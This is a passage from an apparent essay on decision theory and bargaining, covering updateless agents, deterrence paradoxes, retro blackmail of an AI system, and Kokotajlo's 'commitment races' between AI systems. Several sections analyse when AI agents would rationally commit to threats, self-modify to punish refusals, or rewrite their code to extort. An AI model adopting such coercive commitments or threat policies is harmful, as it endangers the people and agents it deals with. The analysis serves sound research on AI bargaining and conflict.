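| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 5 | 1.0 |

An updateless responder who believes that half of all proposers adjust will therefore settle for an even split. If she believes that 60% do, she will demand 9 and walk away with nothing from the other 40%. Her decision theory is the same in both cases. (The same fraction appears from the other side when Yudkowsky advises offering 9 to a robot built to refuse less with at most 55% probability, so that the robot averages 4.95 and its designer would have done better to ask for 5.)

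The break-even point also depends on what the unresponsive proposers offer. If they always offer $x$ instead of 5, the harsh policy does better when $r$ exceeds $x/9$, which is a third for $x = 3$ and a ninth for $x = 1$. So she has the most reason to make an extreme demand when the people she can't influence would give her little anyway.

If she could reliably tell the two groups apart, she could demand 9 from the proposers who adjust and accept 5 from the rest. She would then earn $9r + 5(1-r)$, which is better than any policy in the table unless $r$ is 0 or 1. But a proposer who knew that her demand depended on what she learned about him would want to join the group that never adjusts, because he would then keep 5 instead of 1.

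The question of which prior is reasonable remains open. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, since a wider range of agents will accept them. But he doesn't think anyone can be confident of this for AI systems whose values differ from ours, because some of them may expect to gain enough from exploiting others to justify the risk of conflict. Greater intelligence may not bring agents to the same view either, because how well a bargaining method works depends on whom an agent meets, and systems with different histories may have learned from very different opponents.

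### From refusing to harming

So far the responder has only refused to deal, but an updateless agent can use the same reasoning to commit to harming others. Let $r$ now be the fraction of targets that foresee the threatener's policy and concede, while the rest never do. For the earlier threatener, which demands 6 and would lose 1 by carrying out its threat, the policy gains more than it loses on average if $r$ exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

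That is a much lower bar than 56%, even though the threatener loses something by inflicting harm, while a responder who refuses an offer loses only the money offered. The bar is lower because the threatener would have received nothing without the threat, whereas a responder who demands 9 dollars gives up the 5 she could have had from everybody.

Suppose instead that the threatener could trade peacefully with every target and make $v$ each time, but that threatening them rules this out. Its policy then pays only if

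$$rt - (1-r)c > v, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r > \frac{c+v}{t+c}.$$

Setting $t = 9$, $c = 0$ and $v = 5$ reproduces the responder's 5/9. If the threatener who demands 6 could have made 2 by trading, its break-even point triples from 1/7 to 3/7. The better an agent's prospects of honest trade, the more confident it must be that others will give in before threatening them makes sense.

### Retro blackmail

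The same kind of reasoning can make an agent refuse to be threatened. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who obtains its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least 150 million dollars each. After release, the virus stays dormant for a day and then activates unless the system has wired him 100 million dollars. The researcher is very risk averse, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

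He has reason to be careful, because with $t$ at 100 and $c$ at 150, even a risk-neutral researcher would need the system to pay at least 60% of the time.

Once the virus has been released, a CDT agent pays, because it loses 100 by paying and 150 by refusing. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent compares policies instead. It refuses, because a policy of paying would lose it 100, while under a policy of refusing the researcher never releases the virus and it loses nothing.

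In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher works from a copy of the system's original code. After he takes the copy, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can modify itself to refuse to pay. A CDT agent declines, reasoning that nothing it does now can affect the copy. If the copy leads the researcher to expect payment, the virus will come anyway, and paying 100 million dollars will be better than losing 150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain that the copy would pay would give up 49 million dollars to avoid the modification.

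Making CDT updateless solves the first version of the problem but not this one, because the researcher has an old copy of the agent. The agent must also reason as FDT does and treat that copy as giving the same output as itself. Soares and Fallenstein run their proof search on a simplified version in which the agent cannot modify itself. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0, −100 and −150. The search starts with 0 and finds no proof that paying leads to it, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed. It then checks refusing. If the agent's algorithm refuses, the researcher's copy refuses too, and the virus is not released. This proves that refusing leads to 0, so the agent refuses.

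The agent that refuses to pay relies on the same premises as the responder who demands 9. The researcher must predict the agent's choice, adjust to that prediction, and have no prior commitment to release the virus regardless. Suppose that only a fraction $r$ of blackmailers check whether the agent would pay, while the rest release the virus whatever they expect. The agent then loses $150(1-r)$ on average by refusing and 100 by paying, so refusing is better only if $r$ exceeds 1/3. If the agent believed $r$ was 0.2, it would pay every time.

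Updatelessness lets an agent keep to a policy even when following it leaves the agent worse off. Threateners and their targets both need this ability, so updatelessness doesn't by itself favour making threats or resisting them. An agent's reason to make a threat comes from its beliefs about how many others will foresee the threat, how many of those will give in, and what it could have gained from them peacefully.

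### Causal agents that change themselves

Other agents can acquire the same ability by binding themselves through a third party, as Schelling's house buyer does. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a causal responder, Becky, who promises a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99 of the $100 at stake. If Adam, the proposer, knows about the promise, he has to offer $99.99 to keep a cent. Adam can try to commit first, and according to the essay the game then becomes a race. Becky also needs the friend to hold her to the promise.

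Software may not need the friend. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) points out that a causal decision theorist who expected to face Newcomb's problem would choose to overwrite its own source code. A causal agent that expects to bargain with people who can read its code has a similar reason to rewrite itself to refuse anything below 9, if it thinks enough of them will adjust.

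An agent's values can have the same effect as updateless reasoning, without an unusual decision theory. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* models an ultimatum game between people with different conceptions of their own worth. It finds that a responder with a Kantian sense of dignity secures a larger share, even in a single game, because she is prepared to reject offers.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that modifies itself will do well in problems of this kind that begin after the modification, but will still do badly in those that began before it. If the agent becomes a threatener on Monday, it can influence a target that inspects its code on Tuesday. It sees no causal way to influence a target that is relying on a copy made on Sunday, so such targets give it no reason to make the change. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that humans can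 ignore this problem, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. An AI system can't assume the same if other people have its original code.

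## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Suppose the threatener in the running example has demanded 6 and the target has refused. The threatener can now inflict the harm, in which case the target loses 8 and the threatener loses 1, or it can do nothing and lose nothing. Nobody else is watching, and the two will never meet again. It was useful before the refusal to be an agent that would carry out the threat, because a target that foresaw this might well have given in, but carrying it out now benefits nobody.

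Philosophers took up this puzzle during the Cold War, when the harm in question was nuclear retaliation. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation therefore has conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, and it knows this in advance. Kavka derives three paradoxes from cases like this:

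- It can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong.
- A rational and morally good agent can't form that intention.
- It can therefore be right for such an agent to try to corrupt itself.

The first holds because an intention can have effects whether or not the act follows. The nation wants to have the intention but doesn't want to carry it out, and if the intention works, it never has to. The second holds because an agent can rationally intend an act only if it sees sufficient reason to do it. A good agent can pledge to retaliate, but it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to, so the pledge is only an attempt at an intention. It would have to change what it values, for instance through re-education, or hand the decision to a vengeful person or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka concedes that few real situations have this structure,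 since a bluff is usually enough.

### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

In 1984 David Gauthier argued that the agent has no need to corrupt itself, because retaliating would be rational. He was concerned with rationality and not with morality, so the question was whether retaliation could serve the agent's own aims. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which in outline runs:

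1. Whatever best serves an agent's aims is rational, and forming the intention to retaliate best serves them.
2. Nobody can rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to perform.
3. So retaliating is rational too, even though it does the agent no good when the time comes.

For Gauthier, an agent chooses dispositions before acts, and an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was best to adopt. An updateless agent chooses in a similar way.

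The argument can also be reversed. Someone who is sure that pointless retaliation is irrational can keep the second premise and conclude that nobody can rationally intend to retaliate, however useful the intention would be. MacIntosh also reports an objection by Mark Vorobej, who grants that rational agents choose dispositions first. The best disposition before the attack is to retaliate, but after the attack deterrence is no longer possible and the best disposition is not to retaliate. It is then unclear why the agent should act on the old disposition. Gauthier can answer that an agent expected to choose again would deter nobody. But that only restates the undisputed advantage of being an agent that doesn't choose again.

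MacIntosh thinks retaliation can be rational for a different reason. He argues that an agent should change its preferences if having different ones would better satisfy those it has now, and retaliation may then serve the new preferences. The agent then becomes the spiteful threatener described earlier, for whom inflicting the harm is no longer a loss. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour think Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if precommitments ensure that the threat will be carried out.

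Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denies that retaliating must be rational if intending to retaliate was. Forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions, so it is consistent to call the first rational and the second irrational. Unfortunately, forming the intention, as the agent should, may cause it to retaliate when it shouldn't.

He considers a rejoinder on Gauthier's behalf. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so an agent that gives itself the intention to retaliate must give itself a desire to retaliate, and retaliating would then satisfy a desire it really has. Lewis replies that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it serves one implanted desire at the expense of the agent's desires as a whole. (He also calls the application of the paradox to actual nuclear deterrence "completely bogus".)

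In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit describes a case in which two people each acquire a disposition that benefits them, but the two dispositions together lead to disaster. The two live on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and the other person has to work for him as a slave. The slave then makes himself into someone who ignores threats, and he goes free because there is no longer any point in threatening him. One day the threat-fulfiller forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island unless the former slave gives him a coconut. The former slave refuses, so the threat-fulfiller sets off the bomb and kills them both.

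Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, but not to refuse the coconut. If an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition, as Gauthier held, then the refusal was rational and so, presumably, was setting off the bomb. That is hard to accept, but it doesn't refute Gauthier, who had already accepted that a rational disposition can lead to disaster with bad luck.

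### Gauthier changes his mind

Ten years later Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) proposes instead that an agent should honour a commitment only if it expects to end up at least as well off as if it had never committed itself. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best.

One of his examples concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help now and can get it only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has nothing to gain by keeping his word once his own harvest is in. But even if he keeps it, he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, so on this test he should keep it.

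In another example, a farmer and his neighbour share a lane. The neighbour wants to stop helping to maintain it, because the farmer needs the lane and will repair it anyway. The farmer threatens to let it go to ruin if the neighbour stops. If the neighbour still stops and the farmer carries out the threat, the farmer loses a usable lane. He would rather repair it by himself, as he would be doing if he had never made the threat. So he shouldn't carry out the threat, and because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make it.

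An agent has to honour an assurance only after the assurance has worked, but has to carry out a threat only after the threat has failed. After paying 1,000 dollars in town, Parfit's hitchhiker is still far better off than if he had given the driver no reason to trust him. A threatener that inflicts the harm ends up with −1, compared with 0 if it had left the target alone. An agent could therefore be thoroughly reliable about its promises and still have no reason to carry out a one-off threat.

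But the test can also prevent agreements that would benefit both sides. Suppose that exchanging help is worth 8 to a farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while working alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance has an expected value of 6.4, so he would like to give one. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing to him, keeping his word leaves him worse off than if he had never given it, so under the test he should break it. His neighbour gets 10 if they exchange help, 0 if her help goes unreturned, and 9 if they work separately. Since she expects him to return her help only 80% of the time, helping him has an expected value of 8 to her, which is less than 9, so she declines.

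Gauthier deals with such cases by applying the test to whole policies. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices may lose money on a particular retaliation and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. In the running example, one payment of 6 covers six punishments at a cost of 1 each. A threatener that meets twenty targets, half of whom pay, gains 60 and spends 10, so on this view it can rationally punish every refusal.

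The policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat. Suppose a threat has a 99.9% chance of gaining the threatener 6, but the threatener loses 1,000 by carrying it out if it fails. The threat's expected value is about 5, so an agent that judges policies by expected value would make it. But if the threat fails, the other nineteen targets pay at most 114 in total, so carrying it out would leave the threatener much worse off than if it had never threatened anybody. The threatener therefore wouldn't carry out the threat, and so couldn't sincerely make it.

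The revised view is more plausible than the original, but Vorobej's objection still applies to the last of the twenty targets. By then the threatener has received its payments and would lose nothing by leaving a final refusal unpunished.

### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Game theorists reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *Does Economic Theory Fail?*, a chapter by the economist David Levine, illustrates it with a game between an incumbent firm and a firm that may enter its market. If the entrant stays out, both get 0. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which leaves each with −2, or give way, which leaves the entrant with 1 and the incumbent with −1.

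"Stay out" and "fight any entry" form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own plan alone. The incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight as long as nobody enters. But once the entrant is in, the incumbent would rather lose 1 by giving way than 2 by fighting. The economist Reinhard Selten therefore required plans to be in equilibrium in every part of the game that play could reach, including parts that the players don't expect to reach. This requirement, called subgame perfection, rules out the threat to fight, so the entrant enters and the incumbent gives way.

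Commitment can make the threat credible by changing the payoffs. If the incumbent can arrange beforehand to get −3 for giving way, fighting becomes its best response to entry, and the entrant stays out. But this works only if the entrant knows about the arrangement. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union activates a doomsday machine on a Friday, intending to announce it on Monday, and an American general orders an attack over the weekend.

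Even an incumbent with many markets to defend may need a special arrangement to make its threat to fight believable. In 1978, Selten considered a chain store that has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. Fighting the first few would be worthwhile if it discouraged the rest. But in the twentieth town nobody is left to discourage, so the chain store gives way. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town can't affect the twentieth, and the chain store gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain store never fights. Selten found the reasoning valid but said he would fight the early entrants, which is why he called it a paradox.

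In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little uncertainty is enough to resolve it. If targets think there is a small chance that the threatener always carries out its threats, an ordinary threatener can gain by acting as if it does. The running example fits Kreps and Wilson's model, so their equilibrium gives exact figures for it.

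As before, the last target pays only if it thinks the probability of harm is at least 75%. An ordinary threatener has no reason to punish the last target, so that target must be at least 75% sure that it faces the committed type. The second-to-last target pays at a lower level of suspicion, because an ordinary threatener might punish it too. If an ordinary threatener doesn't punish that target's refusal, it reveals its type and gets nothing from the last target either. So it sometimes punishes, just often enough that a punishment raises the last target's suspicion to 75%. If the second-to-last target starts with a suspicion of 56%, the overall chance of harm is 0.56/0.75, or about 75%, and it pays. Each additional target multiplies the required suspicion by 0.75.

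| Targets left, including this one | Suspicion needed for this one to pay |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

If the initial suspicion is 5%, the first ten of twenty targets pay, or the first ninety of a hundred. The threatener rarely has to harm anyone in the early rounds, but it would harm a target that refused. This would be rational even for an agent that follows causal decision theory, because the remaining targets are watching.

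Uncertainty can make an otherwise empty threat credible even in a single encounter. In the same chapter, Levine describes a result that he, Drew Fudenberg and Kreps published in 1988. There is a 1% chance that the entrant and the incumbent are in a different game, in which a fight gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 0. Only the entrant knows which game it is in. In one equilibrium, entrants in the ordinary game stay out and entrants in the other game come in. An incumbent that sees somebody enter therefore concludes that it is in the other game, where it prefers to fight. So subgame perfection reliably rules out empty threats only when both sides are sure of each other's payoffs.

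None of this gives an ordinary threatener a reason to punish the last target when it knows its own payoffs and nobody is watching. An updateless agent, by contrast, commits to punishing every refusal, including the last, if all twenty targets can read its policy and will pay when they foresee punishment. It then collects 120. In the reputation model, an ordinary agent expects to collect 60 if targets see a 5% chance that it isn't ordinary, and it collects nothing if everyone knows that it is.

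### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case to show what is wrong with keeping to a policy like this. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right-hand box, and would otherwise have left the left-hand box empty. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb, and she is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from her choice.

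FDT recommends that she take the left-hand box, even though it contains the bomb. An agent with this policy almost always finds the box empty and saves 100 dollars. Her risk of death is only $10^{-24}$, so the policy is better for anyone who values her own life at less than $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill objects that the risk is no longer tiny once she knows exactly what each box contains, and that an agent who is certain of the outcome of every option should take the best one.

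Schwarz raises a similar objection with an ordinary case of blackmail. Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and could demand money to keep quiet. If she does, Donald can pay her or expose her as a blackmailer, but exposing her would also reveal his secret, which would hurt him more than paying. Under FDT, he should expose her, because she wouldn't have blackmailed someone whose decision procedure led to that response. Schwarz agrees that Donald would be better off if Stormy knew he would respond this way. But she has already blackmailed him, and Schwarz thinks he should now pay.

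Defenders of FDT reply that their theory assesses policies, and that critics look only at the unlucky cases. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left-hand box, about one burns and the rest save 100 dollars each. An agent who takes the left-hand box only when it is empty has a different policy, and the predictor will put a bomb in her box, so she can't get the benefits of the first policy while keeping the option to abandon it.

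The reply is correct about the policies, but it doesn't settle whether the act is rational. Lewis could accept it in full and still say that it is rational to acquire the policy but irrational to follow it once one sees the bomb. MacAskill likewise suggests assessing acts, rules and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. To show that the act is rational, one has to argue that an agent should act on whichever policy was best in advance. Gauthier argued this in 1984 but later gave up the view.

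### One threat, visibly refused

The same reply applies to a threatener whose target has just refused. Suppose the threatener's prior was that half of all targets foresee its policy and pay, while the other half never pay. A policy of punishing refusals was worth 2.5 on average, and letting them go was worth nothing, since no target that foresaw this would have paid. An updateless agent therefore inflicts the harm, even though it loses 1 and the target loses 8.

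In MacAskill's bomb case, a defender of FDT can say that agents with the right policy almost never see a bomb. A defender of the threatener can't say the same about refusals, because the threatener expected to be refused half the time. On average, its policy inflicts pointless harm in half of its encounters, whereas FDT's policy in the bomb case carries only a remote risk of such harm. But the agent loses only 1 by following the threatener's policy, which makes it easier to believe that a sensible agent would do so.

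Punishing might still benefit the threatener if the target decides by simulating the threatener's response to a refusal, because the threatener may be inside that simulation when it sees the refusal. Punishing in the simulation raises the real threatener's payoff by 6, while punishing a real target lowers it by 1. The threatener should therefore punish if it thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is above 1/7. Even a causal agent that cared about the real threatener's payoff could accept this argument, because its act in the simulation would cause the real target to pay. But the argument works only if the threatener does not know whether the refusal has really happened.

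If the agent does know, it has met one of the targets that never give in. Its policy made no difference to this target, and the harm can't make any difference now. The only reason to inflict the harm is what the policy would have earned from other targets the agent might have met instead. The same reasoning leads an updateless agent to pay 100 dollars in the coin-toss case described earlier, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009 as "counterfactual mugging", because it would have received 10,000 dollars if the coin had landed the other way. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay in that case has no obvious ground for saying it shouldn't carry out the failed threat. Someone who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker isn't committed to paying in the coin-toss case or to carrying out the threat, because the hitchhiker pays for a rescue that has actually taken place.

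So the case for paying the driver, which persuades many people to take policies seriously, gives rather little support to punishing a target that has already refused. Gauthier's later test also separates these two cases. It implies that the hitchhiker should pay, the threatener should not carry out the threat, and the agent who sees the bomb should give up her 100 dollars.

But Gauthier's test also makes agents less able to resist threats. In the earlier blackmail example, refusing to pay keeps the virus away only if the researcher foresees the refusal. If he releases it anyway, refusing costs the system 150 million dollars, whereas without any commitment it would have paid 100 million. Because the commitment has left the system worse off, the test implies that it should pay. The system also cannot sincerely commit to refusing in a one-off encounter, unless the refusal is part of a wider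 policy that leaves it better off overall.

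## When both sides have committed

The responder who demands 9 dollars out of 10 gets them only because the proposer adjusts to her. Suppose he also chooses a policy before the game. "Never offer more than 1" earns him 9 dollars if the responder foresees it and takes what she can get. "Refuse anything below 9" likewise earns her 9 if he foresees it and adjusts. If both adopt these policies, each expecting the other to adjust, he offers 1, she refuses it, and neither gets anything.

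Each agent would do better by giving way than by getting nothing, but updateless decision theory doesn't determine which one should give way. Both agents rank their policies by the beliefs they had before observing anything, so neither policy comes first. Simulation doesn't settle it either, because to predict the other, each agent has to simulate the other simulating it, and that calculation never ends unless one of them stops it with a guess. The guess has to come from a prior, and their priors may differ.

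### The race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this situation gives agents a reason to commit as early as they can. His simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is far worse for both than swerving. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

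Kokotajlo's argument concerns "consequentialists", a term he uses more narrowly than usual for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Even if someone deliberately put such an agent in a bad position, it doesn't treat that as a reason to resist. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and it will give in to any credible threat unless it expects this to invite too many more threats. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

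Alice commits "first" if Bob's choice depends on what he has learned about hers, even if he chooses earlier in time. For example, Bob might fix his policy in January after working out what Alice will probably commit to, while Alice fixes hers in March without having thought about Bob at all. An agent therefore gains by committing before it has learned what others are committed to, which is also when it knows least about whether the commitment is wise.

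Updatelessness intensifies the race to commit. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so a consequentialist that expects others to predict it has a strong incentive to become updateless early. No real agent can work out all the implications of its beliefs immediately, so it has to decide how long to think before committing. All the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each benefits from stopping sooner.

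Would a highly capable AI system really make such a stupid commitment, when humans can already see the danger? Kokotajlo replies that it might have to choose while it is still much less capable than it will later become. People also rarely ruin themselves over threats, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. Few humans can bind themselves for life at will, whereas a program may only have to alter its code, and others may be able to verify the change. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or care less about their reputations. (He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It was fortunate that she couldn't make the threat binding.)

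These points are more a reason to take the problem seriously than evidence that it will arise. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but "weakly held" and says he isn't certain the problem is big. The argument depends on the agents being consequentialists in his sense. An agent that resents extortion, or refuses on principle to reward it, gives others less reason to race to commit first.

### Two standards of fairness

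Resisting extortion can cause a fight too. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each is committed to punishing the other.

The Nash solution, as explained earlier, maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also uses the most that each party could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. If the parties' utilities are $u_A$ and $u_B$, their disagreement payoffs are $d_A$ and $d_B$, and these maximums are $m_A$ and $m_B$, it picks the best outcome for which

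$$\frac{u_A-d_A}{m_A-d_A}=\frac{u_B-d_B}{m_B-d_B},$$

so that both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain.

When two agents divide 10 dollars and both value every dollar equally, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 5 each. The solutions differ if the agents are dividing 10 units of electricity and A can use at most 6 units, while B can use all 10. Suppose each agent values every unit it can use equally, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If A takes $x$ units, the Nash solution maximises $x(10-x)$ for $x$ up to 6, which still gives 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could use, so $x/6 = (10-x)/10$. A then gets 3.75 units and B gets 6.25, which is 62.5% of each agent's maximum.

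A can say that its limit of 6 is irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to give it more than that. One of Nash's four conditions supports this. B can say that under an even split it loses half of its best outcome, while A loses only a sixth. Neither argument is obviously unreasonable. If A has committed to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they demand 5 and 6.25, which is 1.25 more than is available. If the commitments were swapped, they would demand 3.75 and 5, leaving 1.25 unclaimed.

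So these two standards clash only when each agent holds the one that favours it. That could happen through self-interest, or by bad luck if the agents chose their standards before they knew whose equipment would be more limited. They disagree over an eighth of the electricity, but if both have committed to severe punishment, they may destroy all of it and much else.

Even occasional disagreement is expensive. Suppose two agents bargain over 10 dollars, and each independently demands 5 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. They reach a deal only if both demand 5, so bargaining fails with probability

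$$1-0.8^2=0.36.$$

On average 3.60 of the 10 dollars is lost, although each agent makes the fair demand four times out of five.

Demanding 6 earns nothing against this population, because nobody asks for 4 or less, whereas demanding 5 earns 4 on average. A higher demand makes sense only for an agent that expects to meet others who adjust. Let $f$ be the fraction of opponents who see its demand and take whatever is left, while the rest behave as before. Demanding 5 then earns $5f+4(1-f)=4+f$. Demanding 9 earns $9f$, which is more when $f$ exceeds one half. If the agents who don't adjust had all demanded exactly 5, $f$ would have had to exceed five ninths, as in the ultimatum game. The few who demand 6 therefore make an extreme demand slightly more attractive to everyone else, because they lower the average earnings from demanding 5.

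Two agents that both put $f$ at 0.6 will both demand 9. When they meet, they get nothing, because each is the kind of opponent the other thought was in the minority. Neither has miscalculated, and they may even agree about the population as a whole.

### How a rock can beat a clever agent

An agent that knows less sometimes does better. In Slepnev's integer game, described earlier, the human writes 9, and the UDT agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent gives him something like an "epistemic high ground" or a first-mover advantage. He does move first in Kokotajlo's sense, but he still needs to understand the agent well enough to expect it to write 1, and he would get nothing if he were wrong.

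The essay *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces the human with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The rules are almost the same, and each player still gets the amount they name only if the two amounts total at most $10. Against the rock, an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) can get either $1 or nothing, so it names $1, leaving $9 for the rock. If two LDT agents play each other, each can expect at most $5, because the game is symmetrical and there is only $10 to split. The rock therefore does better against an LDT agent than another LDT agent would.

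An agent can't necessarily gain from this by turning itself into a rock. The LDT opponent in the essay gives way only to a rock that nobody made to exploit it. It refuses to give way to an agent that has fixed its demand at 9 for that purpose, or to a robot that such an agent has built.

From this game the essay derives a general result. Take any agent X, and ask what it does against the rock:

- If X always names 1, consider the problem of playing against X. The rock gets 9 in this problem, but X itself averages at most 5 against its copy.
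- If X sometimes names more than 1, it gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than 1 against the rock. A different rock with "$1" painted on it would always get 1.

So every agent does worse than some other agent in at least one problem. The proof works for any decision theory, however well the agents predict each other.

Yudkowsky has claimed that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because it can behave like one. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes him making an exception for cases where another agent will accept a loss to punish a particular way of deciding. The rock problem is such a case, since the LDT opponent gives up a dollar when it refuses a manufactured rock, and it refuses because of how the rock came to be there.

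Critics of the essay object that this makes the problem unfair, because a decision theory can't be expected to win a game whose payoffs depend on which theory the player uses and not just on what the player does. One could easily design a game that pays 100 dollars to everyone who has never used LDT. The author replies that playing against an LDT agent is an ordinary problem for anyone who recommends LDT, and that if such a game is unfair, then LDT agents treat others unfairly.

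The reply has some force, but the result only rules out an agent that does best in every problem. There could still be an agent that does best on average against a particular mixture of opponents. The rock gets nothing when it meets another rock, so it would be a poor choice if most opponents were rocks.

An agent that can't tell natural rocks from manufactured ones has to decide how to treat both. Suppose it expects to meet $n$ natural rocks and $s$ strategists, who will turn themselves into rocks if they expect it to yield and will otherwise split evenly. By yielding to every rock it earns 1 from everyone, or $n+s$. By refusing every rock it earns $5s$. Refusing is better as long as natural rocks are less than four times as common as strategists. Real rocks don't bargain, and somebody usually has a reason for painting a number on one, so a policy of always yielding looks unwise. (An agent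 could also refuse only some of the time, just often enough to make the extreme demand unprofitable.)

### What an agent gives up by learning

The rock has an advantage because it can't learn anything about its opponent. Agents that can learn must choose how much to let their behaviour depend on what they learn. A driver in Chicken could watch the other car and drive straight on only if it swerves. She will then never crash, but if the other driver knows her plan, he can make her swerve by driving straight on. If she instead commits to driving straight on whatever happens, he may swerve, but she will crash into anyone who has made the same commitment.

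An updateless agent therefore gains bargaining power by not letting some piece of information change its behaviour, but it loses whatever it could have gained by responding to that information. The same applies to what it learns by thinking. If the driver works through her opponent's incentives, she may conclude that he has probably committed already and that she should swerve, so she has a reason to commit before thinking much about him.

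She can't escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, others can still exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, she might as well have ignored the information.

An updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, because its policy already covers each fact it might learn. It might change its route because of a traffic report but never change its demand because of the other side's. It still has to choose in advance, though, which facts may affect which acts. If its prior greatly underestimates how many opponents are committed, it will choose to disregard the evidence that would have corrected that prior.

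One compromise would be for an agent to update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to stop calculating, and it still pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, but it may have to give way to an opponent that stopped calculating sooner. The compromise works best if most agents adopt it, and an agent that expects to exploit the others has a reason not to.

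Greater intelligence may not let agents avoid conflicts between their commitments. Some problems get easier as an agent becomes more capable, but playing Go against a copy of oneself doesn't, because the opponent improves just as much. Bargaining may be similar, since more capable agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a slightly larger share. Selection might remove the most reckless agents, much as gamblers who keep staking everything on favourable odds eventually go broke. But agents that always adjust to others could also lose most of what they have, so it isn't clear which kind would survive.

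### Changing one's mind about a commitment

An agent may also commit before it has thought of an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*, using a version of Chicken. A driver, Alice, faces a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and chooses his best response. She gets 0 if she drives straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he drives straight, and −10 if they crash.

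If Alice is certain that the predictor is responding to her policy, she should commit to driving straight on even if she sees him do so, because he will foresee this and swerve. But he may be a "crazy" predictor, who drives straight on no matter what she does. If the probability of this is $p$, always driving straight on has an expected value of $-10p$. If her policy is instead to swerve when he doesn't, both types will drive straight on and she will get −1. So Alice should swerve if $p$ is above 1/10.

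Now suppose that the crazy type has never occurred to her. She commits to driving straight, expecting the predictor to swerve. When she sees that he hasn't, she realises that he might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its original plan, ignoring the new possibility. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of every possibility it is aware of now, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

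For example, if Alice decides that she should have put $p$ at 0.2, driving straight on was worth −2 and swerving −1, so she swerves. This differs from ordinary updating, in which she would raise $p$ because she had seen him drive straight on. If she decides that $p$ should have been 0.05, she still drives straight on, even though she would now expect only the crazy predictor to do the same.

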